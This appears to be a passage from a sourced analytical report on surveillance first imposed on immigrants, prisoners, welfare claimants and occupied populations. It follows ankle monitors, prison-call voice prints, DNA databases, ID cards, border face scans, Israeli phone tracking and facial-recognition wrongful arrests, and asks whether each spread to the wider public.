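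ICE then returned to ankle monitors. *ICE moves to shackle some 180,000 immigrants with GPS ankle monitors* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025) describes a June 2025 memo in which ICE told staff to fit monitors on everyone in the programme "whenever possible". About 24,000 of the 183,000 people enrolled were wearing one at the time. Medill on the Hill found that the number had risen to about 42,000 by February 2026, although total enrolment had hardly changed. In August George Zoley, the chairman of BI's parent company, GEO Group, told investors that it had reached 54,000. Scripps News reports that he also pointed out that the app is far less expensive than the monitors, which means it brings in less money for the company. In the past few years, the harm has become more severe for immigrants without reaching other people.

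Almost everyone now carries a phone that can record where it has been. Like the smart watch that Gilliard compared with an ankle monitor, a phone collects much the same data as a tag without most of the harm, because its owner can leave it at home without being arrested. The harm depends heavily on the penalty. SmartLINK runs on an ordinary phone but still frightens people, because ICE can detain those who miss a check-in. Agencies that buy location data from brokers get something close to a tag's record of a person's movements, so that part of the harm has reached other people in a milder form. Phone tracking developed separately from the tag, however. American phone companies built location-finding into their networks largely because regulators decided in 1996 that emergency services must be able to find people who call 911.

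### Prisoners' phone calls

In 2018 John Dukes, a prisoner at Sing Sing in New York, had to read a set of phrases into a telephone or lose his right to make calls. He told The Intercept (2019) that nobody explained why. The prison was making a voice print, a numerical description of his voice that software could use to recognise him on other calls. By then, American prison authorities had collected hundreds of thousands of voice prints. According to GlobalSpec's *Prisons building an inmate voice database using voice recognition technology*, the Defense Department had paid for early work on the technology to track terrorists, so prisoners were not its first intended targets.

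The people prisoners called had no early warning, because New York's system analysed their voices too, to see who was speaking regularly to several prisoners. Most people who take calls from prison are prisoners' relatives and friends. The Appeal found that county jails also made voice prints of people awaiting trial and could keep them after an acquittal.

Voice prints identify the speaker, and other software examines what they say. In 2017 a company now called LEO Technologies began selling Verus, which transcribes prisoners' calls and flags keywords. At least three states later used it to search for mentions of coronavirus, which was function creep, though perhaps useful. The Marshall Project (2025) reports that the big prison phone companies have since made AI monitoring standard. One of them, Securus, began building its own models in 2023 and trained one on seven years of calls from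 Texas prisons. Its president said the tool could spot "when crimes are being thought about or contemplated".

The sellers can point to some successes. ABA Journal's *Prisons and jails use artificial intelligence to monitor inmate phone calls* describes one prisoner who threatened on the phone to kill his judge and another who was running a prostitution ring from inside. But the sellers chose these examples, which don't show how often the software flags harmless remarks, and a prisoner is unlikely to find out when it does. LEO charged $500,000 to $600,000 a year for a prison of about 1,000 people. Since October 2025, federal rules have let phone companies count monitoring costs when they set the price of calls, according to the Prison Policy Initiative's *Bowing to pressure from jails and companies, FCC raises phone rate caps*, so families can end up paying to have their own conversations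 searched.

LEO launched a voice-recognition product in July 2026. In its press release, it promised that qualified staff would review every finding, but on its product page it invited agencies to "upload any voice sample" and search all conversations for a match (Stan 2026, *New AI listens to every prison call to identify speakers*). In October, ICE asked companies about a system that would recognise both detainees and the people they call (Kimery 2026, *ICE seeks voice biometrics to identify detainees, outside callers*). ICE had not yet decided how long to keep the voice profiles (Manríquez 2026, *ICE Plans AI Spy Tools Targeting Detainees*) and had not committed to buying anything.

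All the buyers in these reports hold people in custody, so voice prints are a case of sideways spread, from prisoners to their families and perhaps soon to immigration detainees. The AI models are too new to classify.

Cox (2026) revealed in *ICE Is Paying AT&T to Dig Through a Mountain of Call Records* that ICE pays AT&T for access to ordinary customers' call records and for help analysing them. Critics say trillions of records may be involved. Phone companies have always kept call records, and the government did not need to test surveillance on prisoners before requesting them.

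Some of the technology was used on other people before prisoners. A British firm, Intelligent Voice, wrote its call-searching software for banks, which must record their staff's calls, before a prison used it. New Scientist's *Prisoners' code word caught by software that eavesdrops on calls* reports that the software detected prisoners saying "three-way", their code for having a relative connect them to a forbidden number. Barclays was using voice prints to recognise its wealthy clients by 2013. Britain's tax office began collecting voice prints from callers in 2017, without proper consent. After a privacy group complained, the data protection regulator made the office delete about five million of them, little more than two years after collection began.

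### DNA databases

Britain's national DNA database opened in 1995 and expanded over nine years from convicted offenders to people merely under arrest. Police usually take a DNA sample with a cheek swab. A laboratory turns it into a profile, a short list of numbers describing a few places in the genome where people differ, and a computer compares the profile with those from crime scenes. At first, police had to destroy the samples and profiles of people who were acquitted. A 2001 law let them keep both, and from April 2004 police in England and Wales could take DNA from anyone they arrested for all but minor offences and keep it whatever the outcome of the case.

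A stored DNA profile can lead police to arrest the wrong person. In 1999 they arrested Raymond Easton, a Swindon man with advanced Parkinson's disease, for a burglary in Bolton, about 200 miles away. His profile, which was on the database because of an earlier family dispute, matched the burglar's at all six places the laboratory tested, but a test of more places cleared him.

The case that changed the law began in Sheffield, where police refused to destroy the fingerprints and DNA of two people who had asked them to. One was S, an 11-year-old boy acquitted of attempted robbery, and the other was Michael Marper, whose partner had dropped a harassment complaint. In December 2008 they won a European Court of Human Rights ruling that limited the keeping of fingerprints and DNA. According to the Home Office's *DNA and Fingerprint Provisions* (2019), the court ruled this way because blanket retention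 of innocent people's profiles interfered disproportionately with their private lives.

Very little changed for over three years. Between April 2009 and March 2012, police added about 1.4 million DNA profiles and removed 1,307 under a procedure for exceptional cases. A new government promised reform in 2010, and Parliament passed the Protection of Freedoms Act in 2012. Brokenshire (2013), in *Protection of Freedoms Act implementation and National DNA Database annual report*, told the House of Commons that the government had deleted 1,766,000 profiles of innocent adults and children. About 480,000 of these came from children, according to Parallel Parliament's *DNA and Fingerprint Databases* (2013). Officials also destroyed 7,753,000 stored DNA samples, which hold far more information than the profiles made from them.

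The database held about 6.97 million profiles in March 2012 and 5.72 million in March 2014. The fall was smaller than the number of deletions because police kept adding new people. By March 2018 the total had risen again to 6,196,278, according to Statewatch's *UK*. But police can no longer keep the profiles of most people they arrest but never charge, and the profiles of people charged with a serious sexual or violent offence but not convicted are normally deleted after three years.

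This spread was partial, and Britain then partly reversed it. The reversal did not help the first group, since convicted adults stay on the database permanently. *Was this an ending*, a history of the deletions, argues that they helped secure the database's future. That seems right, because they removed the people with the best grounds for complaint. The police did not obviously lose by the deletions either. The UK government reported that the database produced as many matches as before, which suggests that the innocent people's profiles had contributed little, though the total could hide the loss of a few important matches.

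The same expansion went ahead in the United States. California's voters approved a larger DNA programme in 2004 (California State Auditor, 2007), and it later covered everyone arrested for a felony. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled five to four that police may take DNA from people they arrest for serious crimes. A forecaster who knew only how convicted offenders were treated in the 1990s could not have predicted which country would reverse the expansion.

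### Finger imaging of welfare claimants

Los Angeles County began scanning the fingers of adults on its cash relief programme in 1991, to catch people claiming twice under different names. It extended the scheme to families in 1994, and a 1996 state law required it statewide for both cash aid and food stamps. Other counties began to receive the scanners in March 2000. Each adult gave two finger images and a photograph, which a computer compared with those of existing claimants. If one adult refused, the whole household lost its aid.

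The case for the system rested on a consultant's estimate of savings in Los Angeles of $59 million to $85 million, against costs of $20.6 million. The estimated savings included aid the county stopped paying to people who did not come in to be fingerprinted. When investigators looked into 137 such cases, they verified that 8 people were drawing aid elsewhere, found other kinds of fraud in 63 cases, and found no fraud in 33. These figures come from the California State Auditor's *Statewide Fingerprint Imaging System* (2003), which also describes how the state went ahead. Federal officials had asked for a cost-benefit study before they would help pay. California skipped the study and went without the federal money.

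The auditor's counts allow a rough comparison of finger imaging with the older method, which relied mainly on computer searches for claims that shared a name, birth date or Social Security number.

| Method | Cases examined | Fraud found | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer matching and tip-offs, 46 counties, 1995–2000 | 1,408 | 583 | 41% |
| Los Angeles and other counties with their own finger imaging, 1995–2000 | 74,770 | 972 | 1.3% |
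| Statewide finger imaging, 2000–2002 | 18,157 | 45 | 0.2% |

Almost all the statewide matches were clerical errors, such as a mistyped number or a family that had moved to another county. The scanners were more than 99 percent accurate at matching fingers, but there was very little fraud to find. California had spent about $31 million by mid-2002, or nearly $690,000 for each proven fraud, and expected to spend $11.4 million a year after that.

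Supporters replied, fairly, that the main benefit was deterrence, which a count of people caught cheating leaves out. California could not test this because it had not recorded who dropped out. The state assumed that about 2.2 percent of claimants would be deterred. Texas and Arizona, which did keep records, put the figure below 1 percent.

There is less evidence of harm than of waste. Campaigners told the auditor that immigrants feared their fingerprints would go to the immigration service, but they had no figures, and 34 of the 49 counties that gave an opinion thought the scans deterred no eligible people. In New York City, Mayor Michael Bloomberg's administration said that finger imaging had identified 1,900 duplicate applicants in a year and saved $5.3 million. The Council speaker, Christine Quinn, said it deterred 30,000 residents, who lost $54 million in federal benefits. Cournoyer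 reports both claims in *Governments Abandon Fingerprinting for Food Stamps*, and each side had an interest in its own figures.

At least eight states fingerprinted food stamp recipients at one time. Texas stopped in 2011, and California, which had 3.8 million recipients, stopped on 1 January 2012. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Jerry Brown ends fingerprinting for food stamp recipients* (2011) had reported that only about half of those eligible in California were claiming food stamps. New York stopped later in 2012, leaving Arizona as the only state with the requirement. California continued to fingerprint cash welfare claimants until July 2018. The law that ended the practice required a replacement that uses no biometric data, according to Government Technology.

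Nothing suggests that the welfare scanners led to finger scans for other Californians. The state takes a thumbprint from people applying for a driving licence, but it began doing so before the welfare system went statewide. This case therefore counts as "no spread" and has no lead time to measure. Claimants still came under scrutiny, however. In 2025 at least 27 states gave the federal government detailed data about food stamp recipients, according to NPR's *At least 27 states turned over sensitive data about food stamp recipients*.

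### Why some grew and others were cut back

Poor results alone did not stop officials from using a technology. A review in Portland concluded that electronic monitoring "generally has few rehabilitative benefits", and the city's authorities capped new tags at nine a day. The number of people wearing them fell from 106 to 47 in a year. Officials elsewhere bought more tags, even though they had access to much the same research.

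Officials compared tags with detention, which was harsher and more expensive. ICE's app cost about $4 a day and a detention bed about $150, according to Biometric Update, so monitoring looked cheap and humane even when the person might safely have gone home with neither. Officials compared finger imaging with computer matching, which the states were already running. The people under surveillance or their families can also be made to pay for tags and call monitoring, whereas the state of California paid for every finger scanner.

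Money may also explain why California ended finger imaging for food stamp recipients six and a half years before it did so for cash aid claimants. The federal government pays for food stamps in full, so when the scanners frightened a family off, local shops lost some trade and the state saved almost nothing. Cash aid comes partly from state and county funds. When New York dropped finger imaging, its officials argued that food stamps bring spending into the local economy (New York State Senate, *Governor Cuomo Announces New York State to End Finger Imaging Requirement*).

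The DNA database was cheap to keep and police valued it, so the government would not have cut it back to save money. It was cut back only after a court that the government could not overrule ruled against it and a new government took office. Separating the innocent from the guilty also carried little political risk. Prison phone recordings can't be separated this way, because a mother and her convicted son are on the same recording.

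The budget and the courts would have been a better guide to where one of these systems would go next than how badly it treated its first subjects. The finger scans and the tags both began with people who could hardly refuse them. The scans differed in that, by 2003, an auditor had counted what they found and the state was paying for them.

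## Identity checks and tracking first used on migrants and occupied populations

In November 2008 the British government began requiring some foreign nationals to hold identity cards, and it said publicly that British citizens would be next. American border officials started fingerprinting foreign visitors in 2004 without saying that citizens would be next, but their cameras now photograph citizens too. In Israel, the security service began using a counter-terrorism system on ordinary people in March 2020, three days after the prime minister announced the idea. The dates in these cases show how much warning people get when a measure reaches them by plan, in small steps or in an emergency.

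### British identity cards

British ministers chose to put foreigners first on the national identity register that Parliament had approved in 2006. From 25 November 2008, students and marriage-visa holders from outside Europe had to get a card with their photograph and fingerprints when they applied to extend their stay. The Home Office expected the cards to cover about 90 percent of foreign nationals by 2015. Airport workers were to follow in 2009, and then young people.

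Pilots and other airport staff objected as soon as the plan reached British workers. In June 2009 the Home Secretary, Alan Johnson, dropped the requirement for them and promised that citizens would never have to hold a card. Sales to the public began in Manchester that November, at £30 each. The National Audit Office's *Managing digital identity* (2026) reports that fewer than 15,000 national identity cards were issued. Both parties in the coalition that took office in 2010 had promised to abolish the cards, and they passed a law to do so that December.

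The coalition renamed the foreigners' cards biometric residence permits and extended them to most people from outside Europe who stayed longer than six months. Online records called eVisas have since largely replaced the permits. A migrant now generates a code on a government website to prove to an employer or landlord that she may work or rent. If the site fails or shows the wrong details, she has no card to show instead.

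Britain never extended compulsory cards to citizens, because the government changed. Police registration of foreigners did not lead to permanent registration of citizens either. Britain required foreigners to register with the police from 1914 and kept a version of that rule for some nationalities until 2022, but it registered the whole population only during the two world wars and for seven years after the second.

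### The 2025 digital identity plan

In September 2025 the warning seemed as though it might come true after all, when Keir Starmer, then prime minister, announced a national digital identity to curb illegal migration. Everyone would have needed one by 2029 to prove their right to work, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Bangor University's *Mandatory digital ID cards abandoned* (2026) reports that 57 percent of respondents to an August 2025 survey supported a national identity card. But about three million people signed a petition against Starmer's plan, and in January 2026 the government dropped the compulsory part.

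In March the government consulted the public on a free, voluntary version, kept in a phone app. By then ministers were talking less about illegal working and more about the inconvenience of having to find a utility bill. Reuters' *Next UK prime minister Andy Burnham drops digital ID scheme* (2026) reported in July that Starmer's successor would scrap this version too. The National Audit Office confirmed in September that the government would not go ahead with its own digital identity.

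Other parts of the system remain. More than 13 million people have used One Login, the government's single account for public services, and officials are working on digital driving licences. Employers must still check that every new worker may work in Britain, and 34 certified private companies offer digital checks. In *UK lawmakers grapple with divide between working digital ID sector, future plans*, Burt (2026) describes certified private checks as close to mandatory.

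These checks are aimed at migrants, but British applicants go through them too, because an employer who checked only people who seemed foreign could break discrimination law. This is an example of Volokh's point that equal treatment can spread a burden. Most citizens spend a minute finding a passport, but the burden was far heavier for the people caught up in the Windrush scandal. Many of them were born in the Caribbean. They had lived in Britain legally for decades, and lost jobs or homes because they had no papers to prove it.

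The 2008 cards gave people some reason to expect the 2025 plan. The National Audit Office lists illegal working among the concerns behind British identity schemes throughout this period. The government intended the 2006 register, like Starmer's plan, to help employers check applicants' immigration status.

But the new plan doesn't seem to have grown out of the foreigners' cards. It relied on One Login and a phone wallet, which civil servants had developed to give people access to public services. Between the two card schemes, the government had spent years on Verify, which left identity checks entirely to private companies. The Institute for Government, a think tank, calls the making of the 2025 plan "very secretive and rushed" and says that it had no budget and at first not much of a team. That would be surprising if officials had kept a scheme ready since 2010. More probably, ministers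 in both periods wanted to be seen acting against illegal working and chose the same remedy. The foreigners' cards would then be closer to an early sign of a wider political pressure, like Cohen's canary, than to a tool later turned on citizens, like Césaire's boomerang.

The cards were also a poor early warning. A forecaster who said in 2008 that citizens would soon have to hold one would have been wrong by 2010, looked right for a few months in late 2025, and then been wrong again. The old scheme's failure may have been more informative than its start. Andy Burnham, the prime minister who cancelled the new scheme, had worked on the old one early in his career. Biometric Update's *The UK national digital ID is dead* quotes his warning about the old scheme when Starmer announced the new one: "it consumed a lot of air time and it didn't actually materialize".

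### Fingerprints and face scans at the American border

After the attacks of September 2001, the United States required men from a list of mostly Muslim countries to register with the government and give their fingerprints. The Border Chronicle's *Tech, War, and the Everywhere Border*, an essay by a campaigner against such systems, says the government deported thousands of them and charged none with terrorism. In January 2004, officials began fingerprinting and photographing people arriving on visas. They extended this to visitors who needed no visa later that year, and to most permanent residents in 2009.

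Citizens entered the system through cameras rather than fingerprint readers. In 2015 Customs and Border Protection, the federal border agency, tested face comparison on returning American citizens at Washington Dulles, in one of its first airport trials of the technology. It then put cameras at departure gates, where citizens and foreigners board the same aircraft and separate procedures would slow down both. By May 2020 it had cameras at gates in 27 airports and had checked more than seven million departing travellers, according to FCW's *CBP isn't alerting air travelers to biometrics collection, watchdog says* (2020). GAO, Congress's auditor, counted 32 airports with departure cameras in July 2022, and by then the agency was scanning faces on arrival at every international airport.

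Before each flight, the agency assembles a small gallery of passengers' photographs from passports, visas and earlier border crossings, and the camera at the gate compares each traveller's face with it. The agency says the software matches more than 98 percent of travellers. At a failure rate of just under 2 percent, about 140,000 of the first seven million travellers would have needed a manual check. Most of these checks probably meant a second look at a passport, but the agency admits that some travellers were improperly delayed.

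The latest federal rule, U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Collection of Biometric Data From Aliens* (2025), took effect on 26 December 2025. It lets the agency photograph every non-citizen who enters or leaves the country by air, sea or land. It also ended the exemption for children under 14 and people over 79. Permanent residents count as non-citizens and can't refuse.

American citizens can refuse to be photographed at the border and ask the border officer or the airline's gate agent to compare them with their passports instead, but they must still go through inspection and prove their citizenship. If a citizen accepts the photograph, the border agency says it will delete it within 12 hours of confirming her identity, whereas it can keep a foreigner's photograph for up to 75 years. Dual nationals who present themselves as citizens of the other country are treated as foreigners unless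 they can prove they are American. The right to refuse applies to these border checks but not to the phone app that immigration agents use to scan faces on American streets.

It is unclear how often citizens refuse. GAO found in 2020 that the signs explaining the choice were sometimes hidden from view, so a low number of refusals would be weak evidence that everyone else had agreed. The agency also acknowledges complaints from citizens who said that when they refused, staff sent them for further inspection or told them they could not board.

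The right depends on the agency's policy. The agency considered including citizens in the compulsory scheme but decided against it after consulting Congress and privacy experts, Engadget (2019) reported. In the 2025 rule, it says it has no plans "at this time" to require citizens' photographs.

The check has spread only partially, since citizens face a milder version. The 11-year lead time overstates how informative the early treatment of foreigners was. In 2004, foreign visitors mainly underwent fingerprinting, which citizens still don't have to undergo when they come home. Face comparison reached both groups at about the same time, so neither had much opportunity to learn from the other.

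### Israeli phone tracking

The Israel Security Agency, usually called the Shin Bet, monitors Palestinian and Israeli extremists. According to a Reuters report in the Lincoln Daily News, before 2020 people knew its phone-tracking technology mostly as a way to find wanted Palestinian militants. But the agency's database, known as the Tool, held records on almost everyone, and agents searched it for a few people, as with the American plate readers. *Who Will Watch the Watchmen?* (Cahane, 2020) reports that the Shin Bet had been secretly collecting data from every licensed phone and internet company in Israel for nearly two decades. The data showed who contacted whom and where their phones were, but not what they said.

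On 14 March 2020, about three weeks after Israel's first confirmed case of COVID-19, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said he would use digital tools to trace infections. A parliamentary subcommittee refused to approve the plan without a thorough discussion, so the government passed emergency regulations overnight. Tracking began on 17 March.

The Supreme Court of Israel described the procedure in *Ben Meir v. Prime Minister*. When someone tested positive, the Health Ministry gave the Shin Bet the patient's name, identity number and phone number. The agency worked out where the phone had been in the previous 14 days and who had been close to it for more than 15 minutes. The ministry then texted those people to tell them to stay at home for 14 days.

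By 3 August 2020 the Shin Bet had examined 43,250 patients and located 499,577 contacts, in a country of about nine million people, according to the government auditor's report, the State Comptroller of Israel's *Use of Security Service's Tech Capability to Assist with Epidemiological Studies*. Of those contacts, 17,719, or 3.5 percent, were infected, compared with about 24 percent of the contacts whom health workers found by interviewing patients. This comparison probably makes interviewing look more accurate than it was, because patients easily remember the relatives they live with, who are also the most likely to catch the virus. Some of the uninfected contacts were also correctly identified, since a person can sit beside a patient for an hour without catching the virus.

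Appeals are better evidence of error. The Health Ministry accepted 62 percent of appeals against quarantine orders in July and August 2020 (Shoval and Yasur Beit-Or, 2020, *Phone tracing of corona patients more effective that traditional contact tracing*). In July alone, nearly 50,000 people got out of quarantine by appealing, according to Israel National News. Some of these may not have been the Shin Bet's errors, but its phone tracking sent 246,000 people into quarantine that month, while interviews sent only 67,000. A ministry representative gave a lower figure, saying the tracking had wrongly quarantined more than 12,000 people (The Jerusalem Post, *12,000 Israelis mistakenly quarantined by Shin Bet's tracking system*). None of these numbers includes people who were wrongly told to stay at home and didn't appeal.

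On 19 March 2020 the Supreme Court limited the tracking to confirmed patients and gave parliament five days to set up committees to oversee it. In the *Ben Meir* judgment of 26 April, the court accepted that the government had acted lawfully at the start of the epidemic but held that the tracking could not continue for long without an act of parliament. Chief Justice Esther Hayut wrote that using the Shin Bet's powers on people who do not intend to harm the state threatens a democratic society. The tracking lapsed in June. Ynetnews reported that even the agency's head, Nadav Argaman, opposed bringing it back, but it resumed on 1 July as infections rose, and parliament passed a fuller law later that month.

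On 1 March 2021, six of seven judges ruled that the government had to limit its use of the Shin Bet for contact tracing. From 14 March, the agency could trace a patient's contacts mainly when the patient refused to cooperate with interviewers or couldn't remember whom he had met, according to the Association for Civil Rights in Israel, one of the groups that brought the case (ACRI, 2021). The government already needed the system less by then, as the Shin Bet's involvement had fallen from between 40 and 60 percent of the time to about 10 percent (The Jerusalem Post, *High Court limits Shin Bet coronavirus surveillance*). The judges did not strike down the law itself, and a new government briefly revived the tracking in November 2021 for the omicron variant.

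Tracking spread to people with full political rights, but the harm spread only partly. Most Israelis never received a quarantine message, and those who did were confined for up to two weeks and perhaps lost some pay, whereas a militant whom the Shin Bet locates may be imprisoned or killed. The court then cut back this wider use. As with the British DNA database, this did not help the group tracked first, because the rulings dealt with the epidemic and left the Tool available for its original purposes.

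### Plans, small steps and emergencies

| Route | First group | Later group | Time between them | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned: British identity cards | Foreign students and spouses, 2008 | Citizens, by choice only, 2009 | 1 year to voluntary cards; compulsory ones never came | No spread |
| Gradual: US border checks | Foreign visitors, 2004 | Citizens, 2015 | 11 years | Partial spread |
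| Emergency: Israeli phone tracking | Wanted Palestinians and other security suspects, from about 2002 | COVID-19 patients and their contacts, 2020 | About 18 years, but 3 days from the announcement | Partial spread, later cut back |

The British plan gave the clearest warning and the most time to act on it. The 2006 act made clear that the register was meant for the whole population, more than three years before the first citizen could buy a card. But that warning came from the act, well before any foreigner held a card, and the experience of foreign students added little to it. The clarity helped defeat the plan, since airport workers knew exactly what to object to and opposition parties could promise to repeal the act.

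The gradual rollout gave people more time to object but less to object to at each step. An American who saw a fingerprint reader in 2004 couldn't tell from it that a camera would later photograph her at a boarding gate, and she never had a chance to object to the whole system at once. When the agency proposed its latest rule in 2020, it received 320 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule without substantive change. Comparing those comments with the three million British signatures is a little unfair, because signing a petition takes seconds and the American rule binds only non-citizens. However, most of the people it binds can't vote out the officials who wrote it.

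The Israeli emergency left almost no time to prepare, but it gave opponents repeated chances to stop the tracking. The first regulations lasted 30 days, and every extension needed fresh approval. Even so, Daily Sabah reports that in 2021 the judges feared the temporary measure was slowly becoming permanent. The American rule has no end date, so its opponents have no renewal deadline they can use to force a new decision. Two cases aren't enough to conclude that emergency measures are generally easier to reverse, but the difference between them is a good reason to ask for an end date.

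The most accurate forecast in any of these cases came from people reading a draft law. In 1998 the Israeli government proposed to let the Shin Bet work in other areas to protect "essential interests of the state". Ze'ev Binyamin Begin, a member of parliament, warned that this could include economic and perhaps social matters. Mordechai Kremnitzer, a law professor, feared that a government might use the agency for purposes it was not created to serve. Parliament narrowed the phrase to "essential national security interests" and passed the law in 2002, and the government relied on that clause to track patients in 2020. Begin and Kremnitzer didn't need to know how the agency tracked Palestinians to see the risk in the wording. Their warnings were in transcripts that stayed classified for 22 years, so the public couldn't read them until the *Ben Meir* case.

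## Facial recognition, from error rates to mass scanning

In January 2020, Detroit police handcuffed Robert Williams on his front lawn, in front of his wife and two young daughters, because facial recognition software had wrongly linked him to a theft. Between October 2025 and March 2026, more than 470,000 people walked past police cameras in Croydon, south London, that compared their faces with a list of suspects. Nearly all of them walked on, and many probably never noticed. Unlike Williams's arrest, this scanning would have happened even if the software never made mistakes.

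Better facial recognition software can reduce the harm from misidentification while increasing the harm from mass scanning, because software that makes fewer mistakes is also more useful for watching crowds. Guariglia (2025), in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, argues that the technology is too dangerous for police to use "whether it is fully accurate or not". Most of the early evidence of harm concerned mistakes about Black people and women. That evidence was a fairly good warning of mistakes about other people, but a poor warning of mass scanning.

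### Match scores and cutoffs

A facial recognition program turns each photograph of a face into a set of numbers, then scores how similar any two photographs are. Its developers train it on photographs of known people until pairs showing the same person score high and pairs showing different people score low. If a score is above a cutoff, the program reports a match. Raising the cutoff reduces false matches but causes the program to miss more true ones.

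In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ran photographs of members of Congress through Amazon's Rekognition program, which matched 28 of them to mugshots of other people. *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, a report from the Federation of American Scientists, recounts that the ACLU had used the default cutoff of 80 percent, and that Amazon replied that police should use 99 percent. These percentages are scores rather than probabilities. When software in Florida gave a score of 93 percent to Robert Dillon, who was not the suspect, that did not mean there was a 93 percent chance that he was.

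The risk of a false match also depends on the number of comparisons. A border gate that checks a traveller against her own passport has one chance of making a false match, but a police search may compare a suspect with everyone in a mugshot file. At a cutoff that lets through one false match in 33,000 comparisons, a program that checked 1.6 million mugshots one by one would return about 48 wrong people. Police searches therefore need a much stricter cutoff, or an officer who can sort through a list of lookalikes. Sorting the list is hard because the innocent people on it were picked for their resemblance to the suspect.

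### Gender Shades and later tests

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the best-known early study of errors, tested commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii on a simpler task than identification, guessing whether a face was a man's or a woman's. Lighter-skinned faces made up 79.6 and 86.2 percent of two existing collections of test photographs, so a program could do well on them while failing on darker faces. Buolamwini and Gebru assembled 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries, and graded each face on a scale of skin types that dermatologists use.

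The programs got the gender of darker-skinned women wrong 20.8 to 34.7 percent of the time, compared with at most 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men. Microsoft responded by balancing its training photographs. When Buolamwini and a colleague, Deborah Raji, retested its program later in 2018, the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 20.8 to 1.5 percent. The study was only indirect evidence about wrongful arrests, because police do not arrest people over a mistake about their gender. But it showed that a program could perform well on average while failing badly on one group, and the retest showed that a company could fix much of the problem within months once someone had measured it.

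The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests identification itself, and in 2019 it found that false match rates often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. The rates were highest for West African, East African and East Asian people and lowest for Eastern Europeans. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains how this can happen even with perfect photographs. If a program gives pairs of strangers from one group higher similarity scores than pairs from another, a single cutoff produces more false matches in the first group. One possible cause is that the developers trained the program on too few faces from that group.

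Programs have become much more accurate since then. The best one in January 2025 missed about one true match in 800 when set to allow one false match in 33,000, and the error rate had fallen by two-thirds in five years. But the relative gap between groups is still large. By FAS's calculations, the ten best programs in March 2025 produced on average 23 times as many false matches for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times as many for women as for men. The top program's false match rate ranged from about one in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 to about one in 50 for West African women over 65.

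The most extreme ratios are unreliable, since NIST has fewer photographs of the narrowest groups, and wrongly labelled photographs in one country's files can look like false matches. The chief scientist of one face recognition company told FAS that the difference between racial groups is only about 1.5 times in practice, though he has an interest in saying so. All these tests also use good-quality posed photographs. A leading program missed about 18 times as many true matches when NIST gave it pictures from a kiosk instead of mugshots, and a still from a shop's security camera is usually much worse than a kiosk picture.

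### Wrongful arrests in the United States

Yu and Wessler, two ACLU lawyers, list 14 people whom American police wrongly arrested after relying on a false result. The table adds Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Kentucky arrested in 2024. It lists all 15 in order of arrest and gives their race where lawyers or reporters have stated it.

| Person | Arrest | Police involved | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
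| Nijeer Parks | February 2019 | Woodbridge, New Jersey | Black |
| Michael Oliver | July 2019 | Detroit, Michigan | Black |
| Robert Williams | January 2020 | Detroit, Michigan | Black |
| Kimberlee Williams | June 2021 | Three Maryland counties | White |
| Christopher Gatlin | August 2021 | St. Louis, Missouri | Black |
| Alonzo Sawyer | March 2022 | Maryland transit police | Black |
| Randal Quran Reid | November 2022 | Jefferson Parish, Louisiana | Black |
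| Porcha Woodruff | February 2023 | Detroit, Michigan | Black |
| Jason Killinger | September 2023 | Reno, Nevada | Not stated |
| Robert Dillon | August 2024 | Jacksonville Beach, Florida | White |
| Javier Lorenzano-Nunez | October 2024 | Phoenix, Arizona | Not stated |
| Alain Vizcay Osorio | 2024 | Florence, Kentucky | Not stated |
| Trevis Williams | April 2025 | New York City | Black |
| Angela Lipps | July 2025 | Fargo, North Dakota | White |
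| Beau Burgess | August 2025 | Orlando, Florida | Not stated |

Seven of the first eight people arrested were Black. Of the seven arrested since, one was Black, two were white, and the race of the other four is not stated. The harm has therefore reached beyond Black defendants, but Black people, about 14 percent of Americans, still make up at least eight of the 15 known cases.

These cases became public in an order that makes the racial pattern look clearer than it was. When Woodruff sued Detroit in 2023, the ACLU counted six known cases, all involving Black people. But police had already arrested Kimberlee Williams, a white grandmother, in June 2021. Hers was the fourth known arrest by date, and it became public only about five years later. According to Yu and Wessler, when the Maryland police applied for the warrants, they did not tell the court that they had relied on facial recognition.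 People who never learn that software picked them out can't report it, so there may have been other early cases, involving people of any race.

Black people were more exposed to these mistakes for at least two reasons. The programs made more false matches among them. Police also often searched mugshot files, and because Black Americans are overrepresented in those files, the programs had more chances to wrongly match a Black person. This helps explain why so many of the early victims were Black, but it doesn't fully explain the arrests.

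Police also failed to make simple checks and ran flawed lineups, mistakes that can lead to the arrest of an innocent person of any race. Oliver had tattoos covering his arms, unlike the suspect. Woodruff was eight months pregnant, but the woman in the video was not. Trevis Williams was eight inches taller than the man the victim had described. In the Parks case, police did not wait for DNA and fingerprint results that would have pointed to somebody else. In at least seven cases, officers put the software's candidate in a photo lineup beside people who looked less like the suspect, and the witness chose the candidate.

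A fairer program would have helped little in the Florida case. Police were looking for a man who had tried to lure a child at a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from Dillon's home. They ran poor-quality surveillance images through a system that uses algorithms from the French company Idemia. A restaurant employee then picked Dillon from a lineup, and police obtained a warrant. FAS found that Idemia was one of three companies that had narrowed the gaps between races, sexes and age groups in successive NIST tests. Even if the Florida police had the latest version, it would not have protected Dillon, a white man whose photograph resembled the suspect's.

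Officials blame the officers who used the software. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs the Florida system, told Hipos and Yu (*Man sues law enforcement*, 2026) that facial recognition results "are never 'matches'" and that the arresting officer had no right to treat one as enough for an arrest. McConvey (*With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, 2026) makes the same criticism of Jacksonville police. The sheriff's office is right that a result alone doesn't justify an arrest, but most of these departments had some version of that rule, and their officers ignored it.

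The earlier arrests were a useful warning for people like Dillon. His arrest came more than four years after Robert Williams's case became public, and Lipps's came five years after. The mistakes were also very similar. Like Reid before her, Lipps went to jail over a crime in a state where she had not been. ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) reports that she spent six months in detention and is suing for $10 million. She could not pay her bills while in jail and lost her home.

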